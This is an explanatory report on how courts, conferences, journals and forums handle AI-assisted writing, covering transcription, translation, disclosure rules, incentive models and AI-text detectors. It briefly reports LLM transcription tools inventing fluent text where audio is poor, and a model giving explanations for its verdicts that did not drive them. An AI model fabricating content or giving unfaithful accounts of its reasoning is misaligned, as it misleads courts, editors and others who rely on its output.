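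Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the legal charity JUSTICE, argues that some developers have accepted this risk as part of the design. Their tools use an LLM to fill gaps when the audio is poor or contains long silences, which makes the output read better but also makes it more likely to contain fabrications. When an older program got a phrase wrong, it tended to print nonsense, so readers could see that they needed to check it, but a fluent fabrication gives them no such warning.

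Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't capture this danger well because it treats every wrong word equally. It is the number of words a program substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. A program with a 1% error rate would make about ten errors in a 1,000-word interview. Dropping ten "um"s would be harmless, but dropping the "not" from "I did not sign it" would turn a denial into an admission. An institution choosing a tool should therefore ask about invented phrases and lost negatives separately, and test the tool on the accents and recording conditions it will have to handle.

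Without the audio, a court may be unable to settle a dispute about what was said. Lefley reports that some tools delete recordings within 30 days as standard. If a social worker's notes record that a parent spoke of suicide, and the parent replies "I didn't say that", the family court has no recording to check. A dishonest parent can also dispute an accurate note when there is no recording to contradict them. Lefley thought it unrealistic to expect vendors to redesign their tools. In criminal cases the police and the Crown Prosecution Service have stressed the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it.

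### Translated statements

A translation replaces the speaker's words, so a rule that requires a witness's own words has to apply to the original statement. Practice Direction 57AC lets witnesses make that statement in any language in which they are fluent enough to give evidence and face cross-examination. A Brazilian engineer who speaks good English, for example, can make a statement in English.

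If the engineer prefers Portuguese, the party relying on the statement must also file a translation. The translator signs the original and certifies that the translation is accurate. In February the Civil Justice Council asked whether anyone needs to enquire further when a translator who has used AI is willing to sign. Further enquiry is probably unnecessary if the translator is competent, because they can compare the two texts line by line, whatever produced the first draft. The certificate is much less reliable if the translator only skimmed a machine's output, and a reader could not tell this from the certificate.

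The Council also asked whether to let parties use publicly available machine translation without a certifying translator, provided that they name the tool and other parties may check the result by using it themselves. It did not want to discourage people who can't afford a translation service. It considered allowing only lawyers to do this, with a duty to name the tool, but thought this "unduly restrictive".

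Naming the tool is a weak check, because the vendor may have updated it since and an LLM can word its output differently each time. Even identical output would show only that the tool is consistent, and it could be repeating a mistake. For example, the Portuguese sentence "Disse que pagaria até sexta" can mean "I said I would pay by Friday" or "he (or she) said he (or she) would pay by Friday", because Portuguese speakers often leave out the pronoun and these verb forms are the same for all three. English requires a pronoun, so the tool has to pick one. If it picks the wrong one, the other side could run the same tool and get the same error. A bilingual reader with the original and the rest of the conversation would catch it.

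The tool's name is still of some use, because the court can learn from it whether the party used dedicated translation software or a general chatbot, which is more likely to polish the text. But the Council worried that naming AI tools in court documents could make it seem that responsibility had passed from the lawyer to the tool, and in its final report it rejected a general duty on lawyers to name them, according to Local Government Lawyer.

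Programs that turn speech in one language directly into text in another are the hardest to check. If an engineer speaks Portuguese and the program produces only English text, a wrong word may be a mishearing or a mistranslation, and nobody can tell which without the recording. A solicitor can avoid this by having the program produce a Portuguese transcript first and then translating the transcript.

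### Keeping a record of the changes

The High Court's decision in Godwin v Godwin, in April 2026, shows what can happen when witnesses keep no earlier version of their statements. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* sets out the judge's reasons. Two brothers, neither with a lawyer, disagreed about how to lay their father to rest. The defendant and his former wife disclosed "limited assistance" with grammar, spelling and presentation from a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT. Both said they had written their own first drafts and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged a word.

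The judge had not received the first drafts, so he couldn't test this. He suspected that "digital assistant" might be ChatGPT's phrase, since people don't usually talk that way. He could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and he approached their evidence cautiously. The law firm Reed Smith concluded in *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* that a court may be unable to separate cosmetic help from real influence afterwards. If the judge had received the drafts, a word processor's comparison function could have separated much of the two in seconds.

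For a spoken statement, the equivalent of the first draft is the recording. The following procedure keeps the path from the recording to the signed text open to inspection:

1. **Keep the recording.** Turn off automatic deletion before the interview starts, and decide how long to keep the file. For a court case, that should be at least until the time for an appeal has passed. JUSTICE accepts that limits on storage and on holding personal data also matter, so "for ever" is not a good answer.
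2. **Save the raw transcript before anyone edits it.** Turn off any function that tidies or summarises. Then play back the passages that matter, paying particular attention to names, numbers, negatives and any text that appears where the speaker was silent. In a translated statement, save the transcript in the original language too.
3. **Log the changes.** Compare the raw transcript with the statement by software and keep the list of differences, along with any instruction given to an LLM. One line can cover all the deleted "um"s. Words that someone added or moved need separate entries, so the supplier's log would show that "it was" appeared in the sentence about Friday. In the Gibson case, the officer's instructions to Copilot showed the court exactly what the officer had wanted from it.
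4. **Have the speaker confirm the text.** Police officers already do this when they take an account by telephone and read it back. For a doubtful passage, the solicitor should ask "What did you mean by 'I think Friday'?", not "You meant the day he promised to pay, didn't you?"

The speaker's confirmation comes last because reading a draft can change what a witness remembers. Practice Direction 57AC says there should be as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly returning to a draft "may corrupt rather than improve recollection". If a solicitor has already corrected the transcript against the audio, the witness needs to read only one nearly finished version.

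The full procedure takes time, since checking an hour-long interview properly means listening to most of it again. An author dictating a forum post can reasonably keep the audio and raw transcript, and check the post against them only where the wording seems unfamiliar.

Lawyers may also worry that a recording would give the other side material to use. Keeping one doesn't in itself oblige a party to hand it over, because Practice Direction 57AC preserves any legal privilege that protects documents made to obtain evidence. If someone alleges that a machine wrote the witness's statement, the party can choose to produce the recording.

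An early recording also helped the prosecution in R v FGD, where a witness had used AI to rehearse for cross-examination. The witness had given their main account in a recorded interview soon after going to the police and "long before resorting to AI". The Court of Appeal could therefore treat that account as unaffected by the coaching, and the jury would have to consider the coaching's effect only on the answers in cross-examination.

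## Asking writers to declare or disclose

Few writers keep a recording of their writing process or a full set of drafts, and few institutions have time to go through them. Most institutions therefore start by asking writers whether they used an LLM. The answer helps only if writers understand the question and don't lose too much by answering truthfully.

### Four forms of statement

A declaration of non-use is a writer's signed statement that no LLM produced the text. New South Wales requires one with every affidavit. In 2026 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required a slightly looser declaration for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report an experiment. Authors had to state how they had used AI, if at all, and attest that it had made only copy-edits or "similar peripheral changes" to the main text.

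The chairs considered these answers when they judged the papers. They normally rejected a paper without appeal only if a detector flagged at least 90% of its passages, or 80% if they had other reasons for suspicion. If the author had declared no AI use, or had declared nothing, 50% was enough, and the chairs rejected 22 papers on that basis. An author who truthfully declares no use therefore faces a lower threshold than one who admits to copy-editing, but the added risk is small because the detector would have to wrongly flag half the passages.

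A disclosure of use describes what an LLM did. In 2026, ICLR, another machine learning conference, required every author who had used an LLM to include one in both the paper and the submission form. Labels on passages, such as LessWrong's blocks, also show where the LLM's text begins and ends, which implies that a person wrote the rest.

The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for writers in the United States, offers a "Human Authored" certification mark for books. Writers may use this logo once they have promised that their work meets the Guild's terms.

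| Form and example | Who states what | What anyone checks | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of non-use: NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | The authors attest that AI did no more than copy-editing | The text, with a detector; in some cases, earlier versions | Rejection, possibly of the author's other papers in the track |
| Disclosure of use: ICLR, 2026 | The authors describe how they used LLMs | Papers that a detector picks out | Rejection |
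| Labels on passages: LessWrong, 2026 | The author marks what an LLM wrote | The text, with a detector and moderators | Rejection of the post |
| Certification mark: "Human Authored" | Each author warrants that the text is human-written | The author's identity | Liability for breach of licence and trademark infringement, possibly fraud |

Under the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author warrants that the book contains no more than a "de minimis", or trifling, amount of AI-generated text. Spelling and grammar tools may correct individual words, but an author who has AI rewrite full sentences cannot use the Human Authored mark. Titles and indexes are exempt. Using AI to develop characters or plot is "outside of the spirit" of the mark even when none of its text appears in the book. The definition covers only text, so it is unclear whether this breaches the licence.

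The Authors Guild does not test the books, because it knows of no truly reliable way to do so. Literary Hub reported that authors submit their work for third-party verification, but according to the FAQ, the outside company verifies only the author's identity. Non-members pay $10 a title, and the Guild limits each author to ten titles a year unless it gives permission for more. By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles.

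The Guild rejects the criticism that this is just an honour system, pointing out that publishers also rely on authors' warranties without verifying them. The comparison is fair for legal liability, but a publisher usually works with the author on the manuscript and has its own money at stake, while the Guild depends on staff monitoring and public reports to find false claims. Readers who see the mark know that an identifiable person has accepted liability for the claim, an assurance they don't get from an ordinary book.

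### Disclosure instead of a ban

ICLR's 2026 policy allowed authors to use LLMs for anything from correcting grammar to producing an entire piece of research, as long as they disclosed it and a human author took responsibility. Reviewers also had to disclose their use. After complaints mounted about LLM-generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. It used detectors only to choose papers for closer checking, and acted only if an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, found concrete evidence such as invented references. An author who concealed heavy LLM use but checked every reference was therefore unlikely to be penalised.

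For 2027, ICLR's organisers made a disclosure section mandatory and listed which tasks belong in it. *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose an LLM's help with hypotheses, proofs, research methods and translation, but only recommends disclosure when an LLM drafts parts of the paper or edits it for readability. This makes sense for organisers who mainly want to know who did the research. A human-only rule needs to require disclosure of drafting and editing instead, because its concern is who drafted the text.

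ICLR also requires its 2027 reviewers to file an initial self-report without using AI. It treats a substantial mismatch between this report and the final review as misrepresentation. Unlike a ticked box, the self-report gives the organisers something to compare with the review.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, also decided against a ban. Its moderators explain that LLMs help some people express their ideas, and that some readers do not object to the result (EA Forum, 2026). They also rejected having no rule, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas.

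At first, authors had to disclose LLM-written text at the top of a post. Some who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary notices. Others posted low-effort LLM text under a notice claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. One reader complained about having to skip notices about copy-editing. Another wanted the notice kept at the top, arguing that votes can sort good research from bad but readers can't tell whose words they are reading.

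On 3 July 2026 the moderators replaced these notices with automatic labels based on a detector's score. A post now gets no label or one of three, ranging from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little LLM text go unlabelled. Authors can preview the label while drafting and dispute it with the moderators. The preview is fair to writers whom the detector misjudges, but it lets an author keep rewording an LLM's draft until the label disappears. Authors also no longer make a statement that the moderators could hold them to.

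The European Union's AI Act requires some publishers to label AI-generated text. Article 50(4) covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate such text must disclose this, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation is responsible for it, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The European Commission says the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Publishers who fail to label risk a fine of 3% of turnover, PPC Land reports.

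On 20 July, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on the duty to disclose. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that "public interest" covers subjects including politics, public health and scientific developments open to public debate. The exception for human review requires that the review be substantive, and it no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after the editor has signed off.

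Suppose a newspaper has an LLM write a report on a council's budget. The report needs no label if an editor checks it thoroughly and the paper takes editorial responsibility, but it does need one if an LLM rewrites the opening paragraphs after sign-off. A missing label therefore isn't evidence that a person wrote the article, so a publisher that sells its articles as human-written still needs a rule of its own.

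### How often writers disclose

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) compares journals' AI policies with what authors did. About 70% of the 5,114 journals had a policy, which nearly always required disclosure. A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76 (about 0.1%) that disclosed using AI for writing. That share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

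He and Bu estimated undisclosed use by counting the adjectives in papers' abstracts. LLMs use some adjectives much more often than people do, so the mix of adjectives in a large batch of abstracts gives an estimate of the LLM-written share. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 11% of LLM-written ones. If it appears in 3% of a new batch, the best estimate is that LLMs wrote a fifth of the batch, because four fifths at 1% and one fifth at 11% average 3%. He and Bu chose the share that best fits the frequencies of all the adjectives together.

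They used this method to calculate that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without policies. But the method applies only to groups of papers, so it can't identify individual authors who broke a rule. It also can't distinguish a polished abstract from a generated one, and it overstates AI use if people have picked up adjectives that LLMs use often from reading LLM text.

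The count of disclosures may be too low as well. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but the publisher Elsevier asks for a separate declaration. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) included these declarations and found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Most of the disclosures were in Elsevier's journals. Authors seem more likely to disclose when a publisher asks them directly and gives them a place to answer.

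Even so, a direct and compulsory question doesn't guarantee a high rate. Medical publishers asked one of everybody who submitted a manuscript:

- AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, examined 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of them. In surveys, 50 to 76% of researchers had reported using AI in their research, although someone who uses AI in general need not have used it on a particular manuscript.
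- Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found declared use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 JAMA Network journals. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024 but only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release, so false positives can't explain much of the 2024 figure. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in Nature that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use, although the publisher required it. The detector couldn't tell generated text from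 edited or translated text, so some who didn't disclose may have thought that their use didn't count.

Computer scientists disclose LLM use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Researchers in this field build LLMs and may be less ashamed to use them. ICLR had also threatened to reject papers that hid LLM use.

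Many of those disclosures gave little information. Nearly all the ICLR ones mentioned editing, and 95 submissions contained the same statement word for word. Those papers did not share authors, although Mohapatra and Pruthi had first suspected that they did. A detector flagged the shared statement as AI-generated. The statement included a promise that the authors take full responsibility for the text, which only 23% of ICLR's disclosures contained.

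Subtracting disclosed AI use from detected use doesn't give the number of dishonest authors, because the two measures mostly identify different papers. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, studied 24 series of economics working papers, in which disclosure rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one paper in five by late 2026. Only about one in eight papers flagged by a detector disclosed AI use, and only about one in seven disclosing papers had been flagged. Most disclosures were about help with coding, data or analysis, which leaves no trace in the prose. Fourie's own disclosure is unusually specific, naming one model that drafted the text, another that edited it and a third that helped with the code.

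### How disclosure affects trust

Writers have some reason not to disclose AI use. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in people who did not. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust falls because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and see work as less legitimate when a machine has done part of it.

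Disclosure reduced trust even when it was worded more softly, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory made no difference, according to a summary by OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the research. It also reduced trust among participants who liked technology, though by less. However, Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it.

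Other experiments had more mixed results. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Mohapatra and Pruthi report that readers judging research summaries speculated about the text's origin when they saw no disclosure, while a disclosure settled their suspicions and raised trust. Fully LLM-written abstracts still scored lowest on trust and quality. These results may differ from Schilke and Reimann's because of whether participants rated the person or the text. *LLM or Human?* cites an earlier experiment in which a label didn't change trust in a text's quality, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. In advertising, disclosure had both positive and negative effects, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026).

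The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect how readers respond. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust on a questionnaire, though both versions led people to check sources more often. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line version. If the result holds up, it is a problem for anyone designing a disclosure form, because the most informative answer would also lower readers' trust the most. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that readers who learn only that an author used an LLM may judge the work before they can see how the author checked it.

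### When disclosure pays

A self-interested writer who has used an LLM will disclose it only if p × L is greater than D, where p is the probability of getting caught concealing it, L is the penalty for getting caught, and D is what the writer loses by disclosing. If p is 5%, L must be more than 20 times D.

Suppose that a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at a conference, and that disclosing LLM drafting would lower this to 27%. If the penalty for concealment is rejection, an author who gets caught loses all 30 percentage points, ten times the 3 points lost by disclosing. Disclosure is therefore the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. At 5%, the author does better by concealing the LLM drafting, unless the organisers also reject the author's other papers or bar the author from the next conference.

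A good detector isn't enough to make p high, because p depends on the whole enforcement process. If a detector flags 80% of LLM-drafted papers, but area chairs find concrete evidence in only 5% of the flagged papers, p is 4%. NeurIPS's lower threshold for authors who declared no use, or declared nothing, raises p for those who concealed LLM use.

Under a ban, a writer who discloses LLM use receives the rule's full penalty. SFWA's amended Nebula rule requires authors to disclose any LLM use, then disqualifies the work of those who do. If the penalty for getting caught is also only disqualification, the loss from being caught (L) equals the loss from disclosing (D), and disclosing leaves the writer worse off than hiding it unless detection is certain. Requiring a declaration may still deter people from using an LLM, but few who used one will admit it.

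JAMA may run into this problem. Perlis and colleagues found that writers of letters and opinion pieces were more likely to declare AI use than writers of original research. In August 2026 JAMA ruled out AI-generated text in letters and opinion pieces, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). If fewer of these writers declare AI use from now on, the editors won't know whether they have stopped using it or are hiding it.

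The calculation also helps to explain unnecessary disclosures like those on the Effective Altruism Forum. A writer who used no LLM may add a notice in case a detector flags the text by mistake. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that disclosing in advance can help an author whose work is wrongly flagged. Harsher penalties would encourage more of these notices and do more harm to the wrongly accused.

The model treats p as fixed, but readers can keep checking a text after it is published. If a novel has a 5% chance of being exposed each year, the chance over ten years is about 40%. A novelist building a career therefore has more reason to be honest than someone who enters one competition under a pseudonym.

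The formula also leaves out honesty. Many authors disclose even when they are unlikely to get caught, because they think readers should know or because they don't want to sign something false. If everyone followed the formula, the disclosure rate at ICLR would probably have been far below 64%. Authors may also disclose because their colleagues do, and as disclosure becomes normal, authors should lose less by disclosing.

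The model also doesn't cover writers who don't know what counts as AI use. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, observes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript but not when it checks grammar or spelling. An author who used a tool for both can't easily tell whether to disclose it. Matsubara adds that authors may worry about either answer, since a journal might mark down a polished manuscript for using AI and wonder why a clumsy one was written without it. Journals can help these authors by asking a clearer question, but not by raising the penalty.

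### A model declaration

A prize jury that wants every sentence composed by a person, and allows only light editing by software, could ask entrants to sign this:

> 1. I composed every sentence of this entry, including its title and headings, except for marked quotations.
> 2. The only software that changed my text was the spelling checker in Microsoft Word or Google Docs, with rewriting suggestions switched off. It corrected only spelling, punctuation and single words.
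> 3. No LLM drafted, rephrased or translated any other part of the entry, and I did not retype an LLM's sentences.
> 4. I asked everyone who edited the entry whether they had used an LLM. As far as I know, nobody used one beyond what clause 2 allows.
> 5. I am not sure whether the following complies: [describe it, or write "nothing"]. If the jury decides it does not, I may replace the passage or withdraw.
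> 6. I will keep my drafts until [date] and show them to the jury on request. The jury may disqualify the entry if I have knowingly made a false statement.

In clause 1, entrants state what they did, which is easier than judging whether a text is "AI-free". The clause mentions titles and headings because people often forget them, and excludes marked quotations so that an entrant who quotes a chatbot doesn't have to sign a false statement.

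Clause 2 names familiar products so that entrants recognise what they use. It also limits what those products may do, in case a company adds new functions. The jury should update the names before each competition. A jury that accepts dictated entries should add dictation software to the clause and specify that it may type the words the entrant says but not tidy them.

Clause 3 rules out the uses that people most often describe as just help. An entrant who had a chatbot smooth a paragraph may believe that they composed it, but will find it harder to deny that an LLM rephrased it. The clause doesn't mention research or feedback because the jury allows both. A court that wanted to know what had influenced a witness would need to ask about research and feedback separately.

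Clause 4 asks entrants to ask their editors what software they used and to report the answer, since nobody can honestly guarantee what another person did. Someone in the position of the second Ars Technica author, who didn't know that a colleague's quotations came from ChatGPT, could sign it truthfully after asking.

Clause 5 lets entrants who are unsure whether their text is allowed ask the jury instead of lying or staying away. They also risk less by disclosing, because they can replace a passage and remain eligible for the prize. The jury has to set a deadline for these questions before judging starts, or entrants could wait to see whether anyone noticed the passage.

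Clause 6 gives the jury something to check besides the entrant's word. It disqualifies entrants only for knowingly false statements, so someone who overlooked one automatic correction is not penalized. This makes a breach harder to prove, because the jury has to show what the entrant knew as well as what the software did. A jury that can't accept this could drop the word "knowingly", but careful entrants could then be disqualified for changes they never noticed.

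## Screening text with detectors and trained readers

An institution that doubts a writer's declaration, or never asked for one, can have software or experienced readers examine the text. Both are now good at recognising a document written entirely by an LLM. But a single LLM-written sentence can break a human-only rule, and neither can reliably find one.

### Measuring how predictable the words are

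Early detectors measured how easily a language model could predict the text. An LLM tends to pick likely words, so the same model or a similar one should assign its output a high probability. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing between at each step. A passage has a perplexity of 4 if the model gave every word a probability of one in four. At one in fifty, the perplexity is 50 and a person is the more probable author.

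Perplexity alone is a poor guide, because it also depends on the subject. A parking notice is predictable whoever writes it, while an LLM asked for a poem about a plumber on the moon will produce some surprising words. DetectGPT, from 2023, dealt with this by making many small changes to a passage and having a model score how likely each version was. Nearly every change made the passage less likely if the model had written it, while some changes made it more likely if a person had. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) credits DetectGPT with a large improvement over most earlier methods that needed no training.

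Binoculars, a 2024 detector, used two closely related models. It measured how improbable the actual words were under one model, then divided that by how improbable the other model's predicted words were under the same model. The moon poem raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if an LLM wrote the poem and is usually higher if a person did.

These methods worked less well on newer LLMs. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested Binoculars at a setting meant to produce few false positives. It detected 97% of the articles written by OpenAI's GPT-4o but only 10% of those written by the company's newer o1-pro.

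### Training a classifier on matched texts

The most accurate detectors today are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, published the method behind Pangram, the commercial detector that has done best in most recent tests. It has four steps:

1. Collect human-written texts in many genres.
2. For each one, have an LLM write a counterpart on the same subject and at a similar length. If the human text is a two-star review of a kettle, so is the counterpart.
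3. Train a neural network to tell the two apart. The subjects and lengths match, so the network has to learn from the writing.
4. Run the network over a much larger collection of human texts and pick out those it wrongly flags. Have an LLM write counterparts for them too, then train again on the enlarged set.

The fourth step reduces false positives the most, because it trains the network on the human texts that are hardest for it to classify. But this training covers only the kinds of text in the collection. Thorat (2026) notes in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* that existing classifiers do well on texts like their training data and less well on others.

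Pangram Labs warns that version 3.3 of its detector is more prone to false positives on bullet-point lists, technical manuals, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference sections from the detector's intended scope and warns about errors in text extracted from PDF files. A conference that uploads a whole paper as a PDF therefore goes against the company's advice. It should submit only the running prose, without references or quotations.

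### Choosing a threshold

A detector gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly flags less human writing but misses more LLM-written text.

Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured this trade-off in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, using 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four LLMs then wrote a counterpart to each. Average lengths ranged from about 80 words for Amazon reviews to nearly 1,000 for extracts from novels. The table shows the error rates of three commercial detectors at three thresholds. Its miss rates cover only the passages by Claude Opus 4.

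| Detector and error | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human texts flagged | 0.10% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangram: LLM texts missed | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero: human texts flagged | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| GPTZero: LLM texts missed | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| OriginalityAI: human texts flagged | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| OriginalityAI: LLM texts missed | 30% | 37% | 42% |

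GPTZero's results hardly change with the threshold because it gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 means something different on each detector, so a rule covering "any text scoring above 0.5" is ambiguous unless it includes the detector's name and version.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many false positives it can tolerate, for example at most one in 200 human texts. It then sets each detector's threshold to meet that limit and compares how much LLM text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector they tested that could meet such a strict limit without missing many more LLM texts. The right limit depends on the consequences of a flag. A forum that only asks authors to revise can accept more false positives than a jury that disqualifies entrants.

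### Error rates on whole documents

Epoch AI, a research group, has since tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on text from newer models. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. Each detector missed at most two of the 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a plain one-line request.

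The largest recent test covers 36,427 documents, averaging about 750 words each, from 24 public collections. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the texts written entirely by an LLM. It flagged none of the 9,687 English texts that the researchers could be confident were written by people. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, so the comparison is not fully independent, but the result agrees with the two tests by outsiders.

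When a test finds no false positives in n human texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. For Epoch AI's 495 passages that is 0.6%, or one text in 165. For the 9,687 documents it is 0.03%, or about one in 3,200. Pangram's makers claim a still lower false positive rate for their own product, 0.0041%, with a miss rate of 0.34% (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*). The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* gives that false positive rate as one error in about 24,000 documents. An outsider would need tens of thousands of texts of known origin to check it.

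These tests also overstate the detectors' accuracy, because real documents have more complicated histories than the test texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had called AI-written and 500 that it had called human. The two detectors agreed on 98% of the articles Pangram had called human but only 78% of those it had called AI-written, although both make few errors on test collections. Nobody knows which detector was right, because nobody recorded how the articles were written. Some may have been human drafts that an LLM had edited.

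### Asking a general-purpose model

In May 2026, critics accused an author of using AI in a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. The author was later cleared of misconduct and won the overall prize.

Desai and colleagues, who tell this story, argue that Granta was only a few months early. They gave general-purpose models one text at a time and asked who had written its prose and who had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% accuracy on prose, but the best models of late 2026 averaged about 94%. Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram's 97% detection rate and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

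Many of the test documents were public, so the models might have seen them in training. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested the models on 200 stories newer than their training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. On 1,000 later news articles, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Some of the flagged articles could be LLM texts that Pangram missed.

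Unlike Pangram, a general-purpose model also explains its verdict, which helps a moderator who wants to know where to look, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict. About a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than LLMs. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they asked again without changing the text. An editor who quotes the explanation to an accused writer may therefore be giving a reason that had no effect on the verdict.

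Judging where the ideas came from matters for rules like SFWA's, which cover any use of an LLM during writing. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 97% accuracy at identifying the source of the ideas in a sample of 860 documents. Results varied between models for stories that people had written in their own words from an LLM's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised 98% of these and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%, so a jury that used a single model would get an answer that depended heavily on which one it chose.

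Conference organisers who screen reviews with a language model also risk exposing anonymous reviewers. When given one anonymous review at a time and asked who wrote it, Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public. A conference that lets its staff screen reviews with such a model should control what they ask it.

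### Readers who use LLMs often

Most people can't recognise LLM-written text, but some are very good at it. Russell and colleagues paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from publications such as the New York Times and half written by an LLM given the same headlines. Four readers who rarely used LLMs, or never used them for writing, did about as well as chance, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. They caught 57% of the LLM articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones.

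Five other readers often used LLMs for writing or editing. In the same first batch of 60 articles, they caught 93% of the LLM-written articles on average and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human-written ones. They then judged four more batches, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles in all five batches. Deliberately rewriting LLM text generally lowers detection rates, but it did not mislead the majority in this experiment.

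None of the five was trained or told which answers were wrong. They looked for words that LLMs overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than LLMs, and that journalists repeat "says" where an LLM varies the verb. The other readers took any elaborate word or neutral tone as a sign that an LLM wrote the text.

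The result depends on combining the five readers' votes. One reader gave too much weight to informal touches and so missed 41% of the LLM articles, including nearly all those by o1-pro. Another wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles overall, and 30% of those in the batch where the LLM was Claude, because this reader didn't know which words Claude tends to overuse. A magazine that relies on one editor's instinct may make as many errors as either of these readers.

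The researchers had also found one outstanding reader and then recruited four more with similar habits, so the experiment doesn't show how many frequent LLM users are as good. An institution can test its own readers on about 50 texts of known origin before trusting them with real cases. It should repeat the test when popular models change. A panel of five cost $10 per article, or $2 per reader, which is affordable for a shortlist but not for every submission.

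### Writers working in a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. The same detectors rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time treated predictable text as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions, which are easy to predict.

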